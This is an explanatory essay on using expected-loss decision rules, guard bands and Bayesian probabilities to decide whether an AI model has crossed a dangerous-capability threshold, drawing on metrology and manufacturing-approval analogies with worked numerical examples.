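# Expected-loss decision rules and the value of further testing near an AI capability threshold

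## What a threshold verdict decides

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the people responsible for an AI model must strengthen its safeguards. The ability might be breaking into well-defended computer systems, or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers of advanced models test new ones for such abilities, and the test often ends in a verdict on whether the model has crossed the threshold. When the model's ability is near the threshold, the test is too imprecise to show which side it is on. Whoever issues the verdict must then choose between the risk of requiring safeguards the model doesn't need and the risk of omitting safeguards it does need, each of which has its own harms.

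Statistical decision theory, the study of how to choose actions under uncertainty, offers a standard way to make the choice. The evaluator assigns a loss to each mistake, works out how likely each one is, and takes the action with the smaller average loss. The evaluator can use the same reasoning to put a value on further testing before deciding. In metrology, the science of measurement, this problem is known as conformity assessment, and examples include mercury in waste water.

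### What follows from a verdict

Several AI companies have written thresholds into their safety frameworks, and crossing one triggers stronger safety, security or governance measures. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, add that laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require frameworks of this kind. The consequences can be large. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches a threshold called High needs safeguards before the company deploys it, and a model that reaches the next one, Critical, needs them even during development. (The company was rewriting the framework by August 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported.)

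A threshold verdict can take weeks to reach. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on the model while testing continued. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

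Nobody directly observes the capability that a threshold concerns. Google DeepMind's researchers therefore define the capability level at which serious misuse could occur, then map it to a concrete score on a set of test tasks (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*). They typically use a low score to argue that the model lacks the capability and so needs no mitigations. A score that is low by chance therefore removes the reason for the safeguards.

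In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators set a threshold at the design stage, clearly enough that experts can later agree on whether the measured capability exceeds it. This is sound advice that helps prevent disputes about definitions, but it doesn't remove statistical uncertainty. Experts may agree on what the threshold means and what the model scored, and still not know whether the model's true capability exceeds the threshold.

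### A score with an error in it

In an invented example, a developer sets a threshold, T, at a true success rate of 50% on a certain kind of hacking task. The true success rate, or *true capability* (θ), is the share of all tasks of that kind that the model would solve. The evaluators draw 100 tasks independently and at random, run the model once on each, and count 44 successes.

A different draw of 100 tasks would have produced a different count. Some draws contain more of the tasks that suit the model, and the model's own answers vary from one run to the next. The *standard error*, written SE, is the typical size of this chance error in the score. For a success rate over n independent runs it is

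SE = √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

Since θ is unknown, the evaluators substitute the observed 44% and get a standard error of √(0.44 × 0.56/100) ≈ 0.05, or about 5 percentage points. The observed score is only a little more than one standard error below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would solve 44 or fewer of 100 tasks about one time in seven.

The standard error covers only chance. A test can also have *shared error*, which shifts every run in the same direction, so more runs do not reduce it. Gekker and colleagues give the case of a model that has seen a test task in its training data and may reproduce the solution from memory, so that the score overstates its ability to find anything new. Clumsy prompting would make the score understate the model's ability. The example assumes for now that the test has no shared error.

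### The coin flip at the threshold

The obvious way to reach a verdict is to compare the score with the threshold. If the model solves fewer than 50 of the 100 tasks, the evaluators *clear* it, meaning they decide it is below the threshold and needs no stronger safeguards. Otherwise they treat it as having crossed the threshold. This comparison is itself a decision rule. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), defines a decision rule as a documented rule for how measurement uncertainty enters into accepting or rejecting an item. The guide calls direct comparison "simple acceptance". Evaluators who use it are choosing a safety margin of zero.

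Suppose the model's true success rate is exactly 50%, the threshold, so the right verdict is "crossed". Its scores scatter evenly around 50%. With 100 tasks, the evaluators would wrongly clear it 46% of the time, slightly less than half because a score of exactly 50% counts as crossed. Increasing the number of tasks to 10,000 would raise that error rate slightly, to 49.6%.

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, proved a general version of this for factories. Their "process capability" has nothing to do with AI: it is an index of how comfortably a production process keeps within its specification limits. Buyers commonly approve a process if the index, estimated from perhaps 20 to 50 parts, is at least 1.33. Write C for the true index, C₀ for the required one, and σ for the scatter of the estimate before division by √n.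 The chance of approval then approaches

Φ(√n (C − C₀)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. When C equals C₀ the expression in brackets is zero for every n, and Φ(0) is one half. A larger sample narrows the scatter of the estimates but leaves it centred on the threshold. The proof needs only an estimate whose error is roughly bell-shaped around the true value and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A success rate over independent tasks meets both conditions, so the result carries over.

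More runs do help when a model is near the threshold but not exactly on it. The table gives the chance that direct comparison clears a model, using the normal approximation and ignoring ties.

| True success rate | 100 tasks | 400 tasks | 1,600 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 48% | 66% | 79% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 34% | 21% | 5% |
| 55% | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% |

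With 100 tasks, a model whose true score is two points over the threshold has about a one in three chance of testing below it and not getting the safeguards it should have. With 1,600 tasks, the chance falls to about one in twenty. The range of true scores for which the verdict is largely luck shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks, so halving that range takes four times as many tasks.

How much this matters depends on how often models land in the zone near the threshold. Jiang and Yang found that processes near the threshold were common in data on 880 manufactured dimensions. There is no such count for AI models, but a capability that grows from one model to the next must at some point either pass through the zone or jump over it.

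### Two errors and the side of the margin

An evaluator can make two kinds of error. A *missed crossing* is clearing a model that is at or above the threshold, which metrologists would call a false accept. A *false alarm* is treating a model as over the threshold when it is below, which they would call a false reject. According to Gekker and colleagues, an evaluation that fails to detect a dangerous capability can lead to decisions with serious risks, while one that is too strict can needlessly burden development or deployment and may lose its credibility before a real danger appears.

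A *loss* is a number that measures how bad an outcome is, in any unit the decision-maker chooses. In the example, a missed crossing has a loss of 9, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and a correct verdict has a loss of 0. The *loss ratio*, R, is the loss from a missed crossing divided by the loss from a false alarm, here 9. Only this ratio matters for choosing between the two verdicts, because multiplying both losses by the same positive number doesn't change which verdict is better.

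The scheme assigns the same loss, 9 units, to clearing a model at 51% and clearing one at 90%, although the second mistake is presumably much worse. Jiang and Yang (2026) use the same two-number loss for factories in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*. They acknowledge that smoother versions exist but keep the simple one because engineers can interpret and apply it directly.

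When the two possible errors carry unequal losses, a margin of zero is hard to defend. The remedy is a *guard band*, a range of scores next to the threshold that are too close to it to clear the model. OIML notes that moving the acceptance limit away from the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely.

Readers who come to this from quality control may expect the guard band on the wrong side. In a factory the threshold is usually a minimum of quality. The costly error is approving a process that falls short, so Jiang and Yang approve only when the estimate exceeds the requirement by some multiple k of the standard error:

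approve if estimate ≥ C₀ + k × SE.

For a dangerous capability, high is bad. The costly error is clearing a model that is too capable, and the guard band lies below the threshold:

clear if score < T − k × SE.

The closer parallel is the limit on mercury in waste water, where a cautious inspector wants a reading comfortably under the maximum.

Even for an upper limit, the side on which the guard band belongs depends on which error is worse. OIML gives the example of a police radar on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. A speeding ticket may end in court, so the officer needs to be very sure that the driver broke the limit. With a standard uncertainty of 2%, being 99.9% sure means writing tickets only from about 107 km/h. The guard band therefore sits above the limit and protects the driver. A developer who feared false alarms more than missed crossings would likewise put the band above the capability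 threshold. With R = 9 it belongs below, and its best width follows from the losses and the standard error.

### From the score to a probability

To reach a verdict, the evaluator needs both the losses and the probability that this particular model has crossed the threshold. The coin-flip calculation does not supply that probability. It started from a known true capability and worked out what scores would follow, but when deciding, the evaluator knows the score and not the true capability.

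Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the probability of each possible value of θ given the observed score. The evaluator starts with a *prior probability* distribution, which expresses how plausible each value was before the test. The theorem multiplies each value's prior plausibility by the chance that a model with that success rate would have produced the observed score, then rescales the results to add up to one, giving the posterior distribution. The relevant *posterior probability* is the part of this distribution at or above the threshold.

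The simplest starting point is a flat prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible beforehand. The posterior is then close to a bell curve centred on the score, with the standard error as its spread. In the example the threshold lies (50 − 44)/5 = 1.2 standard errors above the score, and the share of a bell curve beyond that point is

1 − Φ(1.2) ≈ 0.115.

The probability that the model has crossed the threshold is about 11.5%, or 11.6% if calculated exactly instead of with the bell-curve approximation. This probability is more useful than the error bar that usually accompanies a score. The 95% interval here runs from about 34% to 54%. It includes the threshold, so the evaluator can conclude from it only that both verdicts remain possible.

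A flat prior is convenient, but few evaluators would hold one, because they know how earlier models did and how much more computation went into this one. If they had expected a success rate of about 40%, give or take 10 points, the posterior probability of crossing the threshold falls to about 6%. If they had expected 55% with the same uncertainty, it rises to about 20%. Neither shift is negligible for a test of 100 tasks, and two honest evaluators could differ by that much after seeing the same 44 successes.

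The *expected loss* of a verdict is the sum of the losses from its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If p is the posterior probability that the model has crossed the threshold, clearing the model has an expected loss of 9 × p, since that verdict is wrong only if the model has crossed. Treating the model as crossed has an expected loss of 1 × (1 − p), since that verdict is wrong only if the model has not. At p = 2%, these losses are 0.18 and 0.98, so the evaluator should clear the model. At p = 50%, they are 4.5 and 0.5, so the evaluator should treat the model as crossed.

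The model in the example, at 11.5%, lies between those two cases. Direct comparison would clear it by six points. An evaluator who counts losses must weigh an 11.5% chance of losing 9 units against an 88.5% chance of losing 1. The evaluator can also run more tasks before deciding, at additional cost.

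## Choosing the guard band that minimizes expected loss

Treating the model as below the threshold carries an 11.5% chance of losing 9 units, an expected loss of 1.04, while treating it as crossed carries an 88.5% chance of losing 1 unit, an expected loss of 0.88. The evaluators in the example should therefore treat the model as crossed, although it scored six points below the threshold and probably hasn't reached it. Because the two expected losses are close, a slightly lower score would have reversed the decision. The guard band ends at the score where the two expected losses are equal.

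### The cutoff probability

In units of one false alarm, the two expected losses are R × p for clearing the model and 1 − p for treating it as crossed, where p is again the posterior probability of a crossing. Clearing is at least as good when

R × p ≤ 1 − p.

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (1 + R) ≤ 1, and the rule is

clear if p ≤ 1/(1 + R).

With R = 9 the cutoff is 10%, which the model in the example just exceeds. With R = 1 the cutoff is 50%, so the evaluators choose the verdict that is more likely to be right.

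The score, the number of tasks and the prior all affect p, but the cutoff depends only on the loss ratio, so the people responsible can set it before the test. Evaluators who follow the rule choose the action with the smaller expected loss whatever the score, so no other rule has a lower average loss over many models. This holds only if the losses are right and the prior matches the models that actually come up for testing, and either condition can fail.

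Jiang and Yang derive the same rule for factories, where a buyer approves a process if the probability that it falls short is at most 1/(1 + R). They present the rule as standard decision theory, and their contribution is to connect it to the margins engineers already use.

### From a probability to a margin in points

Evaluators usually want a limit on the score, which is easier to announce in advance than a limit on a probability. Under a flat prior, the probability of a crossing is approximately

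p = 1 − Φ((T − score)/SE).

Requiring p ≤ 1/(1 + R) is the same as requiring Φ((T − score)/SE) ≥ R/(1 + R). Let z be the number of standard errors at which Φ(z) equals R/(1 + R). Statisticians call z the normal quantile of R/(1 + R), meaning the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. The rule becomes

clear if score ≤ T − z × SE,

and the guard band is z × SE wide.

For R = 9, the share is 0.9 and z is 1.28. With a standard error of 5 points, the band is 6.4 points wide and the highest score that clears is 43.6%. The evaluators would therefore clear a model that solved 43 of the 100 tasks but not one that solved 44. At 43, clearing the model has an expected loss of 0.73, compared with 0.92 for treating the threshold as crossed. An exact calculation without the bell-curve approximation gives the same cutoff.

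The next table shows the chance that evaluators clear a model tested on 100 tasks under this rule and under direct comparison. The figures use the normal approximation and ignore ties.

| True success rate | Direct comparison | Guard band of 6.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 98% | 77% |
| 45% | 84% | 39% |
| 48% | 66% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 52% | 34% | 5% |
| 55% | 16% | 1% |

For a model slightly below the threshold, with a true rate of 45%, the guard band raises the chance of a false alarm from 16% to 61%, which adds about 0.45 units to the expected loss. For a model slightly above it, with a true rate of 52%, the band lowers the chance of a missed crossing from 34% to 5%, which reduces the expected loss by about 2.7 units. Whether the band reduces expected loss on average depends on how many models of each kind come up for testing, which the evaluators estimate with their prior.

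A model exactly at the threshold has a 10% chance of clearance, the same as the cutoff probability. Jiang and Yang prove the general result that, as samples grow, the approval rate at the threshold tends to Φ(−z), which equals 1/(1 + R). Further runs don't lower this rate, but they do narrow the band, at some cost, because they shrink SE. With 400 tasks, the band would be 3.2 points, and a score of 44% would clear.

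### Bands for other loss ratios

The loss ratio is a judgement about harms and cannot be derived from test results. The table shows how far the guard band moves as the ratio changes, with the standard error held at 5 points.

| Loss ratio R | Cutoff probability | z | Guard band (points) | Highest score that clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 9 | 10% | 1.28 | 6.4 | 43.6% |
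| 19 | 5% | 1.64 | 8.2 | 41.8% |
| 99 | 1% | 2.33 | 11.6 | 38.4% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 15.5 | 34.5% |

Raising R from 9 to 999 makes a missed crossing 111 times as bad relative to a false alarm, but it makes the band only 2.4 times as wide. This is because the height of the bell curve falls in proportion to e^(−z²/2). About 16% of the probability lies more than one standard error above the centre, 2.3% more than two, and 0.13% more than three, so the second standard error cuts the remaining probability by a factor of 7 and the third by a factor of 17. Each tenfold increase in R therefore adds less to the band than the one before.

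A rough value of R is often good enough because the band widens slowly as R grows. Doubling R from 9 to 18 widens the band from 6.4 to 8.1 points, an increase of less than two tasks in a hundred, so people who disagree by a factor of two about the losses will reach the same verdict on most scores.

The slow growth depends on the measurement error having thin tails. If evaluators estimate the standard error itself from a handful of repeats, their uncertainty about it makes extreme errors more plausible than a normal distribution implies. The usual correction is to use Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails. In an OIML example, a laboratory screens animals for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter, and estimates its measurement error from ten samples. To be 95% sure that a concentration is over the limit, the laboratory needs a band of 1.83 standard errors, compared with 1.64 under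 the normal distribution. The gap grows at 99.9% certainty, where it would need 4.30 instead of 3.09. The running example doesn't have this problem because the standard error of a simple success rate follows from the rate itself, but a score averaged over ten repeats of a long test would.

### The loss ratios hidden in standard practice

Metrologists worked on this trade-off long before anyone tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. Their main reference is JCGM 106, a guide written by a joint committee of eight international measurement and standards bodies. It treats the acceptance limit as a way to balance the two errors and minimize their cost. According to the guide, the limit can be calculated directly given a suitable economic model, but choosing it remains a business or policy decision. *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis* (Phillips and Krystek, 2014) likewise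 distinguishes evaluating the uncertainty, which is technical work, from selecting the decision rule, which involves costs.

In practice, people usually choose a conventional guard band without weighing the losses from wrong decisions. OIML reports that the industrial standard ISO 14253-1 defaults to a band of two standard errors, which limits the probability of wrongly accepting any given item to 2.3%. According to *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from the United Kingdom's laboratory accreditation body, UKAS, a typical band is half the width of the 95% interval and leaves a risk of at most 2.5%.

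Such conventions imply a loss ratio even when nobody has chosen one. If the highest acceptable probability of error is 1/(1 + R), a limit of 2.5% corresponds to R = 39 and a limit of 2.3% to about R = 43. In the running example, a band of two standard errors would be 10 points wide, and the evaluators would clear a model only at 40% or below. Jiang and Yang make the same conversion for a common factory rule, which approves a process if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval meets the requirement. That rule is equivalent to R = 19. The police officer who must be 99.9% sure before writing a speeding ticket acts as if a wrongful ticket were 999 times as bad as letting a speeding driver go.

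An AI developer who clears a model whenever the 95% interval lies entirely below the threshold has likewise adopted a ratio of 39. That ratio may be sensible, but it came from statistical habit, so the developer should check whether it matches the harms involved.

UKAS also allows laboratories to compare the reading directly with the limit, provided that they cap the measurement uncertainty. It calls a decision that takes no account of uncertainty at any stage "worthless". In one of its examples, a vehicle passes if it weighs less than 2,200 kg and the half-width of the 95% interval is no more than 100 kg. For an AI test, the equivalent would be a minimum number of tasks. Such a cap restricts how far from the limit serious errors can occur, but a reading at the limit still carries a 50% risk of error.

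### When larger overshoots cost more

Suppose the loss from an error grows in proportion to the model's distance from the threshold, instead of being a flat 9 units or 1 unit. The loss from clearing a model that has crossed is 9 units per point above the threshold, and the loss from treating a weaker model as crossed is 1 unit per point below it.

The evaluators now need the expected size of each error as well as its probability. Let d be the distance from the score up to the threshold in standard errors, and let φ be the height of the bell curve. The expected overshoot, counting zero if the model is below the threshold, is SE × G(d), where

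G(d) = φ(d) − d × (1 − Φ(d)).

The expected shortfall, counting zero if the model is above, is SE × (G(d) + d). Clearing is at least as good when

9 × G(d) ≤ G(d) + d.

Solving numerically gives d ≥ 0.86. The band shrinks from 6.4 points to 4.3, and the highest clearing score rises to 45.7%. The model that scored 44% now clears, since its expected overshoot is 0.28 points and its expected shortfall is 6.28. Clearing it has an expected loss of 2.5, compared with 6.3 for treating it as having crossed the threshold.

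The verdict changes because a model with this score would on average be only 2.4 points over the threshold if it has crossed, but 7.1 points under if it has not. Under the proportional loss, a missed crossing would therefore probably incur a minor loss and a false alarm a substantial one. The same thing happens with steeper slopes. At 99 to 1, the band is 8.6 points instead of 11.6.

Real losses are probably not proportional on both sides of the threshold. The loss from unneeded safeguards is probably about the same whether the model's true rate is 20% or 40%, but the proportional loss function makes it three times as large at 20%. A more plausible version fixes the loss from a false alarm at 1 unit and lets only the loss from a missed crossing grow. If that loss starts at zero at the threshold and rises by 0.9 units per point, reaching 9 at ten points over, the guard band is 3.1 points.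 If it jumps to 9 at the threshold and then rises by 0.9 units per point, the band is 6.9 points, slightly wider than in the original calculation.

The best width for the guard band therefore depends on whether the loss jumps at the threshold. The harm that criminals could do with a hacking model presumably rises smoothly with its success rate, with no jump between 49% and 51%. That favours a narrower band. But the threshold may also be a published commitment or a legal requirement, and breaking one adds a sudden loss even if the model is only a point over. Evaluators who use the simple two-number loss are assuming that the loss changes only at the threshold.

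### What the evaluators expected beforehand

The formula T − z × SE also assumes a flat prior. Suppose the evaluators had good reason to expect a success rate of about 35%, give or take 5 points, perhaps because a closely related model had scored in that range. Their prior is then a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. This equals the standard error of the test, so the prior and the score carry equal weight, and the posterior is centred halfway between them, at 39.5%. Its standard deviation is 5/√2, or about 3.5 points. The threshold is almost three standard deviations above the centre, so the probability that the model has crossed it is about 0.15%. That is far below the 10% cutoff, so the evaluators should clear the model.

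For a bell-shaped prior centred on m with spread τ, the highest score that clears is

T − z × SE × √(1 + SE²/τ²) + (T − m) × SE²/τ².

When the prior is very wide, SE²/τ² is negligible and the formula reduces to the original rule. The table applies the formula with R = 9 and includes the two priors considered earlier for the same 44 successes.

| Prior expectation | Probability of crossing at a score of 44% | Highest score that clears |
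|---|---|---|
| None (flat) | 11.5% | 43.6% |
| 40%, give or take 10 points | 6% | 45.3% |
| 55%, give or take 10 points | 20% | 41.6% |
| 35%, give or take 5 points | 0.15% | 55.9% |

The wider priors move the limit by about two points either way, roughly as much as doubling the loss ratio does. The narrow prior moves it past the threshold, so an evaluator who held that prior and followed the rule mechanically would clear a model that had solved 55 of the 100 tasks.

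Letting the prior overrule the test would usually be a mistake. Under the same prior, a score of 55% or more has a probability of about one in 400, and an evaluator who sees such an unlikely score should first suspect the prior. A prior drawn from earlier models can easily be wrong about one trained by a new method, and then the rule is no longer guaranteed to give the lowest average loss. A cautious evaluator would write the prior down before the test, keep it wide, and also check what a flat prior implies.

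In manufacturing, the prior has a firmer basis because a factory can measure thousands of similar items. OIML gives the example of ball bearings that must wobble by less than 2 micrometres. Past production averages 1 micrometre with a spread of 0.5, and about 4.2% of bearings exceed the limit. The manufacturer wants no more than 0.1% of its output to be faulty bearings that pass inspection. With a standard error of 0.25 micrometres, meeting this target requires a guard band of 1.3 standard errors, and the manufacturer also throws away good bearings amounting to about 7.5% of output. A factory that rarely made bearings near the limit could use a narrower band.

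King and Nayak (2023), in *An Economic Model for the Value Attributable to High-Quality Calibrations*, derive the cutoff differently. They imagine a manufacturer who takes a reading each day to decide whether the machinery has developed a fault. A fault raises the average reading from 0 to 1, and measurement error has a spread of σ. The manufacturer stops production if the reading is above some cutoff. Raising the cutoff means fewer needless stoppages but more missed faults. King and Nayak look for the pair of error rates with the lowest total cost, whereas earlier studies, they write, took both rates as given.

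Let q be the probability of a fault and R the cost of a missed fault relative to a needless stoppage. Rearranged, their solution puts the cutoff at

½ + σ² × ln((1 − q)/(q × R)).

The manufacturer starts halfway between the two average readings and then adjusts for how common faults are and how much they cost. In the worked example, a missed fault costs twice as much as a needless stoppage, and the error rates are the conventional 5% for needless stoppages and 20% for missed faults. King and Nayak work backwards from these figures to a σ of 0.40 and a fault probability of 15.5%, which put the cutoff at 0.66. The manufacturer tolerates a higher rate of missed faults, even though they are the worse error, because faults are uncommon. At a reading of 0.66, the probability of a fault is one third, which is 1/(1 + R) for a cost ratio R of 2. Minimizing total cost over the two error rates gives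 the same rule as comparing the expected losses after each reading.

King and Nayak assume that faults are rare or cheap enough for production to be profitable even without testing, which keeps the cutoff above one half. That assumption does not carry over to dangerous capabilities. With R = 9, the cutoff falls below one half once the prior probability of a fault exceeds 10%. Their model also has only two states, sound and faulty by a fixed amount, so it leaves out the hard cases, in which an AI model is slightly over a threshold.

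### The rule on simulated and real factory data

Jiang and Yang tested the guard band on simulated processes and on manufacturing records. In the simulations, they drew samples of 20 to 200 parts from processes whose true index ran from 0.80 to 2.00, against a requirement of 1.33. They applied direct comparison and the guard-band rule to the same samples, usually 10,000 for each setting. The guard band made the most difference for small samples and for processes close to the requirement. For example, a process with a true index of 1.32 passed much less often as the loss ratio rose.

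Their headline figures are for a process at exactly 1.33 and samples of 32 parts.

| Loss ratio | Expected loss, direct comparison | Expected loss, guard band | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 39% |
| 10 | 4.02 | 0.55 | 86% |
| 20 | 8.05 | 0.53 | 93% |
| 100 | 40.57 | 0.38 | 99% |

These reductions are less impressive than they look, because simple arithmetic predicts them without a simulation. At the requirement itself, direct comparison approves about half the time and the guard-band rule approves with probability 1/(1 + R), which gives a reduction of 82% for R = 10 and 98% for R = 100. The losses under direct comparison also rise in proportion to R, so Jiang and Yang must have counted approval at exactly 1.33 as an error, even though their own definition treats such a process as good enough. They acknowledge that the guard band increases the expected loss for processes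 slightly better than the requirement, because the buyer rejects more of them.

The manufacturing records better show how often the rule matters. They contain 32 measurements of each of 880 product dimensions. Under direct comparison, 396 of the dimensions passed. Jiang and Yang then applied the guard-band rule at several loss ratios. They used the normal formula for the 582 dimensions with roughly bell-shaped data and the bootstrap for the other 298. The bootstrap redraws measurements at random from the sample many times, recalculates the index each time, and takes the share of results below 1.33 as the probability that the process falls short.

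| Loss ratio | Approvals reversed, out of 396 | Reduction in estimated loss, bell-shaped data | Reduction in estimated loss, other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5% | 8% |
| 5 | 22 | 25% | 40% |
| 10 | 41 | 46% | 62% |
| 20 | 65 | 65% | 78% |
| 50 | 76 | 83% | 90% |

At a loss ratio of 10, the guard band changed 41 of the 880 verdicts, or about 5%. Every change was from approval to rejection, and nearly all the affected dimensions had estimates close to 1.33. Only about 8% of all the dimensions had an estimate within 0.20 (roughly one standard error for 32 parts) of the requirement. The 41 changed verdicts accounted for a large share of the estimated loss.

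The losses are estimates because nobody knows the true capability of these 880 dimensions. Jiang and Yang could not count actual mistakes, so they calculated the loss from the same probabilities that the guard-band rule uses to reach its verdicts. The rule is built to minimize that estimated loss for each dimension, so it could not have come out worse than direct comparison. The percentages show how much the choice of rule matters if the probabilities are right. Checking the probabilities would require later evidence on which of the approved processes turned out to be bad.

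When they are wrong, the guard band can give little protection, as a smaller simulation with skewed data shows. With a loss ratio of 10 and 32 parts, direct comparison approved the process 99% of the time, and the expected loss of 9.9 implies that nearly all of those approvals were errors. The guard band from the normal formula still approved it 94% of the time and the bootstrap guard band 91%, reducing the expected loss by only 4% and 7%, respectively. Jiang and Yang read the result as support for the method because both versions beat direct comparison, but both still approved a bad process more than nine times in ten.

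The likely cause is an index designed for bell-shaped data, which overrates a skewed process in almost every sample. Because the samples share this error, a guard band built from the standard error doesn't cover it. If clumsy prompting lowers scores on an AI test by ten points, a model with a true success rate of 52% will score around 42% and clear a 6.4-point guard band more often than not.

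## Setting the losses, and rules for when they are disputed

The loss ratio of 9 has so far been an assumption. To estimate the ratio, evaluators have to compare the consequences of each wrong verdict with those the right verdict would have had for the same model.

Doctors make a similar comparison when they choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, derives the probability of illness above which a doctor should treat. If treatment costs a healthy patient c in side effects and leaves a sick patient better off by g overall, that probability is

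c/(c + g).

For an AI model, the treatment is the safeguards. Dividing the top and bottom of c/(c + g) by c gives the familiar cutoff 1/(1 + R), with R = g/c. Because g is a net gain, the loss from a missed crossing is the harm that safeguards would have prevented minus the loss the safeguards themselves would have caused.

### What goes into each loss

A missed crossing leaves a dangerous model without safeguards until someone notices and corrects the mistake. The harm that safeguards would have prevented is roughly

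added probability of severe harm per year × size of the harm × years until correction.

Only the added probability counts, because some attacks would happen without AI and some attackers would get past the safeguards. For cyber attacks, Anterola and colleagues multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. They do this with and without the AI model and take the difference. It is less clear whether to subtract the harm that criminals could do with a competitor's model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that subtracting it could lead each company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

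The time until correction depends on how the developer releases the model. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can add safeguards after release. If the company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies. Some harm also arrives late. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 12-month limit would leave out harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

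A false alarm leads to delay, spending on safeguards and refusals of legitimate requests, such as those from people who test their employer's network for weaknesses. The loss from these refusals is hard to measure in money. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators estimate an activity's benefits from company revenue, a method that would miss much of the value of a scientific advance made with AI.

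### A worked estimate

Suppose the evaluators in the running example use these invented figures. Without safeguards, a model over the threshold raises the annual probability of a severe attack by 10 percentage points (plausible range 3 to 30). The attack would do $20 billion of damage ($4 billion to $100 billion), and the developer would need six months to discover and correct the mistake (three to twelve). The safeguards, including delay and refused use, cost $100 million ($30 million to $300 million), whether or not the model is over the threshold.

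The prevented harm is 0.10 × $20 billion × 0.5 = $1 billion. A missed crossing therefore loses $900 million, which is that harm minus the safeguards' cost of $100 million. A false alarm loses the $100 million, so the ratio of the two losses, R, is 9. The cutoff probability is the cost of the safeguards divided by the harm they would prevent, which is 10% here.

The range for damage is wide partly because definitions of severe harm differ so much. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Its Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the Preparedness Framework attaches no probabilities to its risk tolerances.

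The table changes one input at a time and keeps the standard error at 5 points.

| Input changed | R | Cutoff probability | Guard band (points) | Highest score that clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10% | 6.4 | 43.6% |
| Added probability 3% a year | 2 | 33% | 2.2 | 47.8% |
| Added probability 30% a year | 29 | 3.3% | 9.2 | 40.8% |
| Damage $4 billion | 1 | 50% | 0 | 50.0% |
| Damage $100 billion | 49 | 2% | 10.3 | 39.7% |
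| Correction in 3 months | 4 | 20% | 4.2 | 45.8% |
| Correction in 12 months | 19 | 5% | 8.2 | 41.8% |
| Safeguards cost $300 million | 2.3 | 30% | 2.6 | 47.4% |
| Safeguards cost $30 million | 32 | 3% | 9.4 | 40.6% |

The model that scored 44% clears in four of the nine rows, so whether it clears depends on the losses. A model that scored 38% would clear in all nine.

If every input takes its most alarming value, R is 999 and the guard band is 15.5 points. At the opposite extreme, the safeguards cost $300 million and prevent $30 million of harm, so they would not be worth their cost even for a model that had crossed the threshold. In that case, the developer should move the threshold instead of debating the size of the guard band.

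Evaluators who are unsure of a loss should use its average, which can be well above the middle value. If damage of $4 billion, $20 billion or $100 billion is equally likely, the average is about $41 billion. Using that average instead of $20 billion raises R from 9 to about 20 and widens the guard band to 8.3 points.

Anterola and colleagues' illustrative figures give a much higher ratio for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. The researchers estimate that public access to a model this capable would add $67.9 billion a year in expected cyber harm. With six months to correction and $100 million in safeguard costs, R would be about 340 and the guard band 13.8 points, if the safeguards prevented all of that harm. Nearly three quarters of the harm comes from phishing and other common attacks, which defenders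 also use AI to stop. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the harm from those attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, but the band would narrow by only 1.4 points. The inputs are the researchers' own rough judgements, and a model this capable may be well past the threshold, so the calculation is a poor guide to one that has only just reached it.

### The judgement inside a fixed error rate

Many organisations skip this estimate and fix an acceptable probability of error. Like the metrologists' conventional guard bands, a limit a on the probability of a crossing implies a loss ratio, R = (1 − a)/a, which is 19 for a 5% limit. In the worked estimate, where safeguards cost $100 million, an organisation that sets a 5% limit is in effect assuming that the safeguards would prevent $2 billion of harm, and one that sets a 1% limit is assuming $10 billion. People who find it hard to state a loss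 ratio may find it easier to say whether such a figure looks too high or too low.

Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) quotes Carl Hempel's argument that rules for acceptance have no clear meaning until someone assigns values to the possible outcomes. Heather Douglas gives the example of research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, where too many false positives lead to overregulation and too many false negatives lead to underregulation. A scientist who picks a significance level is trading one kind of error against the other.

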